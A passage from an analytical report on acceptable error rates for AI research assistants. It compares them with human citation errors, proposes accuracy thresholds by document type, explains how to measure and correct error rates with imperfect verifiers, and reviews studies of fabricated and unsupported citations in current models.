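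None of these studies counted claims that lacked a needed citation, and few examined review articles, the closest human equivalent of an assistant's report. Results vary so much that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find an error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

People also make many errors when they extract data for a systematic review, which uses a set method to find and combine the studies on a question. Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper (2017), in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, found six studies of these errors. One compared three reviews of the same eight trials and found error rates from 8% to 42%, depending on the review and the outcome. Those rates have very small denominators, and the researchers treated their own review as the correct one. Another study found a median error rate of roughly 25% for both inexperienced and experienced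 extractors.

A third study checked the data for two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials statistically. In 63% of the meta-analyses, the data for at least one of the two trials contained errors.

Simpler tasks have much lower error rates. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) combines results from papers published between 1978 and 2008. It warns that different ways of counting can change an error rate by a factor of two or more.

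| Human task | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Describing what a cited medical paper found (Baethge and Jergas) | 16.9%, of which about half are major |
| Finding information in medical records and entering it in a study's database (Garza and colleagues) | 6.57% |
| Typing data from a form (Garza and colleagues) | 0.29% |
| Two people typing the same data and resolving differences (Garza and colleagues) | 0.14% |

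There is therefore no single human error rate to match. When an assistant summarises a paper's argument, the work is similar to the first task, but copying a number from a table is closer to typing. By human standards, a 5% error rate would be good for the summary and terrible for the number.

### Whether matching people is enough

The argument for holding assistants to a human standard is that readers have to get their information somewhere. If authors seriously misrepresent 8% of the sources they cite and an assistant misrepresents 4%, rejecting the assistant leaves readers with more errors. The assistant should be compared with whatever the reader would otherwise use, which may be a rushed colleague or a quick web search rather than a journal article.

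A lower error rate can still produce more errors in total if the number of reports grows. Suppose a team that wrote ten reports a month, each with 100 claims, now uses an assistant to write 100. If the error rate falls from 8% to 4%, the number of bad claims rises from 80 to 400. Good claims also rise, from 920 to 9,600, so readers may still be better off. That depends on whether they needed the extra reports and whether the team still has time to check them.

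Errors by a widely used model may also be harder to notice because many people receive the same ones. If 1,000 people each ask a different human expert the same question, and each expert has an 8% chance of error, about 80 people will get a wrong answer. Any of them who compare answers with others will probably discover the disagreement. If all 1,000 instead ask one model that always gives the same answer, and it has the same 8% chance of error, there is an 8% chance that everyone is misled. The average number of people misled is still 80, but comparing answers would not reveal the error.

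Real models fall between these extremes. When Kalai and colleagues repeatedly asked a model for a birthday it had not learned, it gave a different date each time, so a user could have detected the guess by asking again. A misreading caused by ambiguous wording in a source seems more likely to recur.

Models can also share tendencies in which papers they select, which an error rate per claim doesn't measure. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) had a model write two reviews of research on food systems, one from papers it had selected and one from papers the researchers had selected. Both selections came from the same 280 papers, but they overlapped by 20%. The first review was mainstream and politically neutral, while the second was critical and addressed power, although nobody had asked for either approach. The comparison covers a single topic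 and doesn't show that the researchers' selection was better. But even if every claim in both reviews were accurate, they would give readers different pictures of the field.

Public opinion would be a good reason to hold AI to a stricter standard than people only if it reflected a real difference, such as an AI's text having no author to question or hold responsible. A false claim about a drug harms a patient equally whoever wrote it. Ipsos found that trust falls significantly when people discover mistakes in an assistant's news summaries, but that alone doesn't show that they would forgive a journalist for the same mistake. Lower tolerance for AI errors would give vendors a commercial reason to reduce them.

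The human error rate also reflects what authors do, which falls short of what journals ask of them. Baethge and Jergas call their result "sobering" and recommend that authors read every paper they cite and that editors do spot checks. Matching the human error rate is a sensible minimum for deciding whether to use an assistant at all, but a poor target for a document people will rely on, particularly since checking some kinds of claim now takes very little effort.

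### Different limits for different errors

How strict a limit should be depends on both how much harm the error does and how easily the author could have prevented it. A fabricated reference attached to a true, well-known fact may do less damage than a real paper cited for something it never found. But anyone can look up a reference, and a program can do most of the checking, so there is little excuse for publishing a fabricated one. Zero is therefore a reasonable limit for fabricated references, and it is the limit used by the courts and several conferences.

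In practice, a zero limit means that when someone finds a fabricated reference, the author holds the report back, removes or replaces the reference, and rechecks the claim it was supposed to support. A person first has to confirm that the reference is fabricated, since automatic screening like ICLR's also flags genuine papers.

An error rate of zero is much harder to achieve for misattribution and overstatement, because detecting them means reading the source and judging the claim against it. Limits for these errors can vary with how far the claim departs from the source and how much depends on the claim. Major and minor errors in the medical studies differ in the first respect. On the second, Baethge and Jergas cite an earlier study by Baethge, in which 21% of wrong quotations were rated highly important to the paper's message, 74% moderately important and 5% negligible.

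Setting a separate limit for each category of error prevents an assistant from offsetting an invented trial result by getting many dates right. A single score for all errors, with more points for worse ones, would allow this, though it would fill a gap in the rule by Kalai and colleagues, who acknowledge that it treats all errors as equally serious. Separate limits require judges to categorize each error, and they will often disagree about the less serious ones.

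An average error rate can also hide weak areas. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, AI-assisted extraction got about 9% of patient characteristics wrong but 25% of cost data. The overall error rate was 13%, so someone who relied on it would have expected about half as many errors in the cost data as there were.

Another standard is whether the errors change the conclusion. Garza and colleagues quote the US Institute of Medicine's definition of good data as data that "support the same conclusions as error free data". This standard can give a different result from counting errors. In one study covered by Mathes and colleagues' review, half of the systematic reviews checked contained errors. All of these errors changed the numerical results, but the study reported that none affected a review's conclusions.

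This standard is closest to what most readers care about, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because an author whose errors are found can always say that the conclusions still hold. It does not protect readers who take a single figure from a report and use it elsewhere. It works best alongside a limit on errors, as a way to decide which claims are critical.

### What guidance on evidence reviews asks for

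People who write systematic reviews have thought about acceptable error rates more than most, because doctors and governments act on their results. Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *ARISMA*, propose a standard for using AI in such reviews, which they refined after consulting 21 researchers and information specialists. They set no general error rate and state that their rules don't assume that a universal threshold exists.

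The closest number to an acceptable error rate is for screening, in which a model decides which papers might be relevant. Moghaddam and Alipour give 95% recall as an example of a target, meaning the model finds 95% of the relevant papers. Each team has to choose its own target in advance and test the model against human decisions on a sample. If the model, its instructions or the collection of papers changes, the team has to test again. Retesting makes sense for research assistants too, since an error rate measured on last year's version is weak evidence about this year's.

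For the content of a review, ARISMA specifies who must check what:

| Part of the review | What ARISMA requires |
|---|---|
| Descriptive details, such as a study's country | AI may fill these in; people check all or a random sample |
| Interpretations, such as themes or mechanisms | AI may suggest these; people decide |
| Numbers that go into combined results | A person checks every one against the source |
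| Draft text | A person checks each sentence that affects the conclusions |
| Final review | No unsupported or AI-invented claims |

The last row amounts to an error rate of zero, but the checks can't guarantee it because the people doing them also make mistakes. Guidance for reviews written by people is similar. According to Mathes and colleagues, the Institute of Medicine requires at least two researchers to independently extract numbers and other critical data. Cochrane, which publishes medical reviews, considers this particularly important for outcomes but does not require it for study characteristics.

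A team can show that it carried out required checks more easily than it can prove that its report has fewer than one error in 2,000 claims. But a team could do every check carelessly and still comply, and the checks alone don't show how many errors remain. It therefore makes sense to require both the checks and a maximum error rate.

Researchers can set an accuracy target before testing a model. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* describes a test in which researchers decided beforehand how accurate the model had to be to work alongside a human reviewer, and the model met that target. It gave correct or satisfactory answers for 92.4% of the data points and completely false ones for 5.2%. False answers were more common when the article didn't contain the information, so a test that includes only questions the article answers would make a model look safer than it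 is.

### Thresholds for four kinds of document

The table below combines these approaches for four documents. The penalties, numbers of claims and acceptable risks are illustrative assumptions, and anyone using the table should replace them with their own. A critical claim is one that could change the conclusion or what a reader does. A serious error is a claim that its source does not support or that is materially stronger than its source.

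| | Private briefing | News article | Policy report | Clinical guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims needed to make up for one wrong critical claim | 9 | 49 | 99 | 999 |
| Minimum confidence for a critical claim | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Claims in the document (critical ones) | 40 (5) | 30 (10) | 200 (20) | 500 (50) |
| Acceptable chance of any serious error among critical claims | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
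| Resulting limit per critical claim | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Limit on serious errors in other claims | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Limit on minor errors | 10% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Fabricated references | None | None | None | None |

The second row follows from the first by the formula L/(1 + L). The fifth follows from the third and fourth, assuming that errors are independent. In the policy report, for example, 20 critical claims with a serious-error rate of 0.1% have a 98% chance of containing no serious errors. The limits for other claims and for minor errors are based on judgement rather than a formula.

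Each critical claim in a document has to meet the confidence threshold, and the average across those claims has to meet the limit below it. A guideline with 50 critical claims, each exactly 99.9% likely to be right, would meet the threshold but not the limit, because it would have about a 5% chance of containing a serious error.

The private briefing has the loosest limits because one person reads it and can ask questions before acting. If that person is about to make a large investment or decide on an operation, the briefing should meet the limits in one of the stricter columns. A briefing that colleagues forward and quote can also end up being used like a policy report without being rechecked.

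The limits for the briefing are within the range that people achieve when they describe sources, or stricter. The limit for critical claims in a clinical guideline is one error in 5,000, which is seven times stricter than the average error rate when two people type the same data. Publishers should not expect to meet it by choosing a better assistant, and one careful human check might not be enough either. But the guideline in this example has only about 50 such claims, so two people can check every one against its source.

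## Measuring the error rate

A limit such as one error in 1,000 claims is useful only if someone can check whether an assistant meets it. Measuring an error rate takes six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of reports on the kinds of question the assistant will have to answer.
2. Split each report into claims.
3. Pair each claim with the sources it cites.
4. Judge whether those sources support it.
5. Rate how serious each failure is.
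6. Calculate the error rate and its uncertainty.

### From reports to verdicts

Checking every claim in a long report is often too much work. Huang and colleagues checked about 40 per report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong. Excluding errors the researchers planted, 27% of the checked claims failed. That is not the average error rate of the reports, because the sample favoured risky claims.

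Such a sample can still give a fair average if each group of claims counts in proportion to its share of the report. Suppose a report has 200 claims, of which 50 look risky. A verifier checks 20 risky claims and finds four errors (20%), then checks 20 of the others and finds one (5%). The raw rate is 5 out of 40, or 12.5%. But risky claims make up only a quarter of the report, so the estimate for the whole report is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 8.8%.

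The measured error rate also depends on how the verifier splits the text. "The course helped people fall asleep sooner, wake less often and miss less work" is one sentence with three claims. If the source supports the first two but doesn't mention work, the error rate is 100% by sentence and 33% by claim.

Measuring an error rate also requires deciding which statements to count. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) counted every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, August 2025), an audit of AI search engines and research assistants, counted only statements that helped answer the question. For Gemini's research tool, that left 12% of the statements, or about three per answer, so its error rate is weak evidence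 about the rest of the text.

Some claims need several sources. Liu, Zhang and Liang give the example of a sentence that says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one source for each half. They count it as supported because the two sources together cover it. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, judge each source separately, so each would get only partial credit. The verifier in *CompareDR* may combine sources but may not supply missing steps in the argument, which is a sensible compromise.

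How partial support is scored can change which assistant ranks first. Fan and colleagues gave each citation 1 point for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. Qwen's assistant had a higher average score than OpenAI's (0.55 to 0.49), but a smaller share of its citations had full support (69% to 71%).

To grade severity, the verifier should decide which claims are critical before seeing the verdicts, because a claim is easier to dismiss as unimportant once it has turned out to be wrong. The verifier then calculates separate rates for serious and minor errors, since each has its own limit. Someone who also needs a single score could count a minor error as a fifth of a serious one, so two serious and five minor errors in 100 claims would make 3 points.

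### Three rates from one small report

Liu, Zhang and Liang define two measures of citation quality. Citation recall is the share of claims that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. A partly supporting citation counts towards precision only if the claim needs it, as in the cycling example. The unsupported-claim rate is 100% minus citation recall, so it includes both claims with no citation and claims that their citations don't fully support.

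Suppose a short report about the invented insomnia course cites three sources. A is the trial itself, B is a review that describes the trial, and C is a survey of how doctors diagnose insomnia.

| Claim | Sources cited | Cited sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The course lasted eight weeks. | A | A |
| The trial enrolled 412 adults. | A, C | A |
| Participants fell asleep 19 minutes sooner than people on a waiting list. | A, B | A, B |
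| The course costs less than sleeping pills. | C | None |
| Most participants finished the course. | None | None, although A gives this information |

Three of the five claims have full support, so citation recall is 60% and the unsupported-claim rate is 40%. Four of the six citations support their claims, so citation precision is 67%.

If the assistant deleted the citation to C from the fourth claim, precision would rise to 80%, although the claim would be no better supported. The unsupported-claim rate would stay at 40%, but the error rate in a study that counted only claims with citations would fall from 25% to zero.

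Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call a statement unsupported only if no source listed anywhere in the report supports it. By that definition, the fifth claim counts as supported because A supports it, and the rate is 20%. This definition tests whether the assistant had evidence, but a reader who wants to check the fifth claim still doesn't know where to look.

High precision therefore doesn't imply a low error rate. In the same audit, 58% of the citations from Perplexity's research tool were accurate, yet no listed source supported 97.5% of its relevant statements. These figures are hard to reconcile unless nearly all the accurate citations were attached to statements that the audit excluded as irrelevant.

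### How much the verifier matters

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used five automatic verifiers to judge the same set of cited answers to scientific questions from four open models. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to as much as 18% with the strictest.

They also tested the verifiers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled:

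| Verifier | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| OpenScholar's own check | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

DeBERTa-NLI, the strictest model, rejected three quarters of the claims that people considered supported, so it's likely that many of the extra failures it found in the real answers were false alarms. The low failure rate from AttrScore-3B isn't reliable either, because the model missed nearly half of the unsupported claims.

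The verifiers also differed in which citations they flagged as wrong. Three of them checked the same 300 cited sentences. According to the percentages in Goo and colleagues' paper, AttrScore-3B flagged 13 sentences and GPT-4o flagged 20, with only five in common. Agreement between pairs of verifiers was 0.27 to 0.30, on a scale from 0 (no flagged sentences in common) to 1 (identical lists).

Much of the difference comes from the verifiers' different cut-offs. The same three verifiers were about equally good at ranking supported claims above unsupported ones, and got the order right in 87% to 90% of pairs. But cut-offs don't explain all of the difference, because only nine of AttrScore-3B's 13 flags were among the 53 that DeBERTa-NLI raised. If only the cut-offs differed, all 13 would have been.

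These verifiers are small or old, and current models may agree more often. However, the newer models tested in *How Are Citations Wrong?* also struggled with claims that were slightly too broad or only partly supported. Published error rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same verifier and procedure.

### When specialists do the checking

Human experts are also an imperfect standard. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students to check research reports on questions in their own specialities. A quarter of the claims the students received were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by altering genuine sentences, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification.

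The students judged 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly. Of these claims, 120 contained planted errors, so someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. If the students simply marked each claim as supported or unsupported, they accepted at least 33 of the planted errors. Their accuracy on ordinary claims could be quite different, because most ordinary claims are sound.

Huang and colleagues then improved the labels with a method they call Audit-then-Score:

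1. Experts label the claims on their own, and these labels become the first version of the answer key.
2. An AI verifier judges the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with the key, it has to submit evidence.
3. An expert compares that evidence with the reasons for the existing label and changes the label if the new evidence is stronger.
4. The researchers score the AI verifier against the revised key.

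They repeated this with three increasingly capable verifiers, and accuracy on the test claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%. In the first audit, the AI's evidence led experts to correct about 32 wrong labels and to change about four correct labels to wrong ones. The experts kept about 19 correct labels that the AI had wrongly challenged.

The study had no comparison group that reviewed the claims again without AI help, so some of the improvement may come from having more time. The method also can't correct an error that the expert and the AI share, since only a disagreement prompts an audit. This happened with about 11% of the test claims in the first audit. An answer key that AI verifiers have repeatedly revised may also come to favour similar verifiers, so Huang and colleagues plan for experts to recheck it from time to time.

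The audits took only about a third of the experts' total time. Anyone who needs a reliable set of labelled claims should probably have an expert label them, then have a second verifier challenge the labels with evidence.

### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

If a verifier makes mistakes at a known rate, simple arithmetic can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier flags. Specificity is the share of supported claims that it passes. The observed error rate combines the errors it catches with its false alarms:

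observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a verifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of claims as unsupported. The true rate of unsupported claims is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. In a sample of 1,000 claims, about 93 would be unsupported. The verifier would catch about 75 of them, miss 18 or 19, and wrongly flag about 45 of the 907 sound claims.

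Some papers define the terms the other way round, treating a supported claim as the thing to detect. Swapping the two values in this example gives a true rate of −11%, which is impossible.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of this uncertainty arises because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

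The same problem affects citation checks. Suppose the 12% in the earlier example came from 1,000 independent claims, and the sensitivity and specificity came from 100 unsupported and 100 supported claims that people had labelled. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 3% to 15%. Labelling 400 supported claims instead of 100 would narrow it to between 5% and 13%. Labelling 400 unsupported claims instead would hardly change it, because when errors are rare, most claims are supported and the false-alarm rate matters most.

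*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for an interval that accounts for both sources of uncertainty. It suggests first labelling about ten claims of each kind, then using the results to decide which kind needs more labels.

The correction can't make a mediocre verifier accurate enough to test a very strict limit. A verifier with a specificity of 0.95 flags about 5% of the claims in a flawless report, so if the true error rate were 0.1%, false alarms would far outnumber real errors. A person can remove the false alarms by rechecking every flagged claim. Dividing the number of confirmed errors by the sensitivity then gives an estimate of the total, including errors the verifier missed.

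The formula also assumes that the verifier makes mistakes at the same rate on the labelled claims as on the reports. The reports can contain a different share of errors from the labelled set, but the formula fails if their claims are easier or harder to judge, as Goo and colleagues' figures illustrate. DeBERTa-NLI flagged about 18% of the 300 real sentences. With its scores on the labelled test claims, the formula gives a true error rate of −261%. GPT-4o's scores give −126%, and AttrScore-3B's give −14%. Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible result can mean that the labelled data don't represent the material under study. Here, the verifiers evidently rejected a much smaller share of sound claims in the real answers than in the test.

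A less extreme mismatch gives a plausible but wrong result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well AI judges marked two models' answers to exam questions, using sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on one model's answers and only 0.18 on the other's. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.18 it multiplies any error in the inputs by more than five. When Fiedler used a single set of labels to correct both models' scores, one comparison ranked the worse model ahead with high confidence. Anyone comparing assistants should therefore label some claims from each.

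### How many claims to check

A sample with no errors puts an upper bound on the error rate but doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If each of 300 claims independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of finding no errors is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Finding no errors in 300 claims therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1%. For n claims, the bound is roughly 3/n, a rule that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples larger than 30.

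The guide also advises asking how thorough the search for problems was. If the verifier catches only 80% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate when none of 300 claims is flagged rises to about 1.25%.

The table applies this rule to the limits suggested earlier for critical claims in four kinds of document. It assumes a perfect verifier and independent claims.

| Document | Limit per critical claim | Critical claims to check, with no errors | Documents needed |
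|---|---|---|---|
| Private briefing | 2.1% | 143 | 29 |
| News article | 0.5% | 600 | 60 |
| Policy report | 0.1% | 3,000 | 150 |
| Clinical guideline | 0.02% | 15,000 | 300 |

Huang and colleagues' experts spent more than 400 hours checking 944 claims against the whole literature. At that pace, 3,000 claims would take nearly 1,300 hours. Comparing a claim with its cited source is usually faster, but few organisations could test the strictest limits on error rates this way.

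Errors also cluster within reports, as explained earlier, so claims from the same report are not independent. Checking 100 claims from one report therefore gives less information about the assistant than checking one claim from each of 100 reports.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error in a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages. The test was therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. In another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%, so the size of the effect has to be measured for each test.

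To calculate the standard error for grouped claims, score each claim 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Then subtract the average error rate from each score, and add up the results within each report. Square each report's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of claims:

standard error = √(sum over reports of (report's total)²) / number of claims

Suppose ten reports have 30 claims each, and 15 of the 300 claims are wrong, an error rate of 5%. Treating the claims as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. If all 15 errors are in one report, a formula that accounts for the grouping of claims by report gives 4.7 points, and the sample is of very little use for predicting the next report's error rate.

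When a check finds no errors, this formula gives zero, so the evaluator has to assume a degree of clustering. Suppose the correlation between the errors of two claims in the same report is 0.05. If 300 claims from three reports are all clean, they are equivalent to only about 50 independent claims, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 6%. The same number from 30 reports is equivalent to about 207, which lowers the bound to about 1.4%. Checking a few claims in each of many reports is therefore better than checking every claim in a few reports.

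### How a published rate can mislead

Even with a large sample and a careful correction, an error rate can be misleading because of what the verifier read or left out.

Some verifiers read only an abstract or the start of a document, so they wrongly call a claim unsupported when the evidence appears later. Goo and colleagues found that cutting each passage off at a fixed length inflated the unsupported rate severalfold. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a verifier they built to draw on full documents was right 83% of the time, while checkers that used the same language model but relied on search snippets were right 52% to 58% of the time. Reading only the abstract can also hide an assistant's overstatements, because the limitations that would expose them often appear later in the paper.

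When a verifier leaves out pages it can't open, it can remove the worst citations from the count. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15% of web addresses and left them out of any calculation that needed the page's text. Some of these pages were behind a paywall, but others may never have existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 5% to 18% of cited addresses did not work and 3% to 13% were hallucinated.

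Counting every unreachable page as an error would be unfair too. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an AI judge marked 2.7% of 6,852 citations as unverifiable, and in about a quarter of those cases it wrote that it could not access the page. The fairest approach is to give a range. Suppose 15 of 100 citations are unreachable and five of the other 85 fail. Dropping the unreachable ones gives 5.9%, but the true rate could be from 5% to 20%.

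If a study covers only claims with citations, an assistant can score better by citing less, as the insomnia example showed. Such a study should at least include the number of claims without citations.

None of these rates covers contrary evidence that a report leaves out. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues checked for such omissions in answers to debate questions, and called an answer one-sided unless it included points both for and against. GPT-5's research tool had the lowest rate of unsupported claims of those they tested, but 55% of its answers to these questions were one-sided. For other kinds of question, someone who knows the subject could list the essential findings before reading the report, then count how many it leaves out.

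A verifier may also favour text from a related model. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge several assistants, including OpenAI's own, and GPT-5's research tool scored best. Favouritism doesn't seem to explain the whole result, because the same judge found 59% of statements unsupported when GPT-5 used ordinary web search, compared with 12.5% for the research tool. But the judge's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with those of human annotators on 100 test items, so some bias is possible.

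People setting up a verifier can also unintentionally tune it to one assistant. Fan and colleagues, some of whom work for Qwen's developer, Alibaba, adjusted their judge's instructions until its scores matched those of human experts on 120 reports, all by Qwen's assistant. They then used the judge to compare that assistant with three others. Its match with experts on Qwen's reports doesn't establish that it is as accurate on the other assistants' reports, though it may be.

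## Error rates of current systems

The best assistants now rarely invent references, but many of their citations still don't support the claims attached to them, and their summaries of medical evidence often contradict expert reviews. Researchers measured these problems with different verifiers and definitions, so the results can't be combined into a single error rate. Most of the results are also for models that companies have since replaced.

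### Fabricated references

In a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 40 fields and found fabrication rates from 14% to 95%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch) cites both results. Nearly all studies of this kind have the model produce references from memory.

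Recent leading models do much better than earlier ones. On 2 November 2026, Owen Queen and James Zou of Stanford University published a paper in which they retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Most of the findings had weakened substantially or no longer held within 15 months of publication. Fabricated citations were one of their case studies, and Turner (2026) reports in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that the leading models' rate of fabrication is now at or close to zero.

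Turner doesn't list rates for individual models, and even a rate slightly above zero would put fabricated references in some long reports.

Rao and colleagues studied invented web addresses in the answers of systems that can search. They tried every address in ten systems' answers to 100 research questions. If an address didn't load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. The table shows five of the ten systems.

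| System | Addresses checked | Did not load | Probably never existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI's deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than ordinary models with search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two such agents, and Gemini's supplied nearly three quarters of the addresses. The other agent, OpenAI's, had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary models. It is also doubtful that the rates are lower bounds, as Rao and colleagues describe them, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented, which raises the rate.

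These systems are now outdated, and newer ones seem to invent fewer addresses. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and sent 1,000 prompts to models from the same four companies, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using the same categories as Rao and colleagues, they found that 1% to 2% of cited addresses were invented.

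*OpenBioRQ* tested three models that could search scientific databases and found that only 0.7% of their 4,863 citations pointed to a record that doesn't exist. The first count was more than ten times higher because the databases had temporarily refused some requests and the checking program recorded those papers as missing. A high measured fabrication rate may therefore reflect errors in the checking program more than fabrication by the model.

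### Why fabricated references still increase in print

Retraction Watch reported that the share of biomedical papers with a fabricated reference rose about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026. That share can rise even while the best models improve.

Papers that test language models take a long time to come out. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured the delay for 1,845 publications that compare language models. Half of them appeared more than 15.6 months after the release of the model they tested. In 2026, 69% of them covered models that were at least a year old. Turner gives the example of a *PLOS One* article from April 2026 that drew conclusions about generative AI from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

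Papers written with a model's help go through the same peer review as those studies of models, so a fabricated reference in a journal article from early 2026 may well come from a model used in 2024 or 2025.

Authors also don't all use the best models, and error rates can vary widely between models, from 14% to 95% in *GhostCite*. The three models in *OpenBioRQ* had the same tools, but GLM-5.1 invented about 15% of its identifiers while the other two invented less than 1%.

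A model that can search the web may still answer from memory. Tay expected early on that basing answers on retrieved documents would reduce or even eliminate references to nonexistent papers, but this works only if the model retrieves something. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web in response to 825 of them and GPT-5.3 in response to 140. The prompts covered many topics, and a request for references would probably trigger a search more often. Still, an author who asks a chatbot for a supporting reference can't assume that it has looked one up.

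The number of fabricated references depends on both how many authors use models and how often the models fabricate them. If use grows tenfold while the fabrication rate halves, the total still grows fivefold.

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. The rate in journals should start to fall within a year or two if the main cause is publication delay, but it could stay high for much longer if the main cause is weak models or use without search.

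### Citations that do not support their claims

One answer in *OpenBioRQ* stated that a COVID-19 vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic illness. The figure was roughly right and the answer named the right trial, but the identifier it gave belonged to an eye study that does not mention vaccines.

To find such cases, the study used a language model to check whether the title and abstract of each cited paper supported the claim. The table shows the verdicts of the main judge, GLM-5.1, and the share of claims that a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, rated unsupported.

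| Model | Citations to real papers | Full support | Partial support | No support | No support (second judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The overall rate of 11% to 16% counts only citations that gave no support. If full support is required, 63% of the citations failed according to the main judge. The share of citations giving partial support is 28.1% in the paper's text but 46.7% in its table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

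A recheck of 149 citations against the full text found that 16.1% had no support, so reading only abstracts doesn't seem to have inflated that rate. A few people without medical training also checked a sample and flagged fewer citations than the models did. No medical expert has checked the verdicts, and all three tested models are weaker than the leading commercial ones.

The commercial models in *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026) did worse, though that study's test was stricter. Each model searched the web and wrote reports with citations. A program then opened every link, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the specific facts in the claim.

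| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open-source) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

All of these models have newer successors, but the newer versions in the table don't do better than the older ones. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5. Some of this may be noise. The study describes a set of 130 questions, but the percentages of questions on which each model produced a cited report (such as 83.3% or 96.7%) fit a total of 30 and can't come from 130. A ranking based on 30 questions could easily change with a different 30.

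The method was also strict. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it, though it may have been meant for only some of them. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. According to Rao and colleagues, the creators of one of the study's two question sets measured citation accuracy of 78% to 94%. They tested other systems, but the verifier probably explains much of such a large gap.

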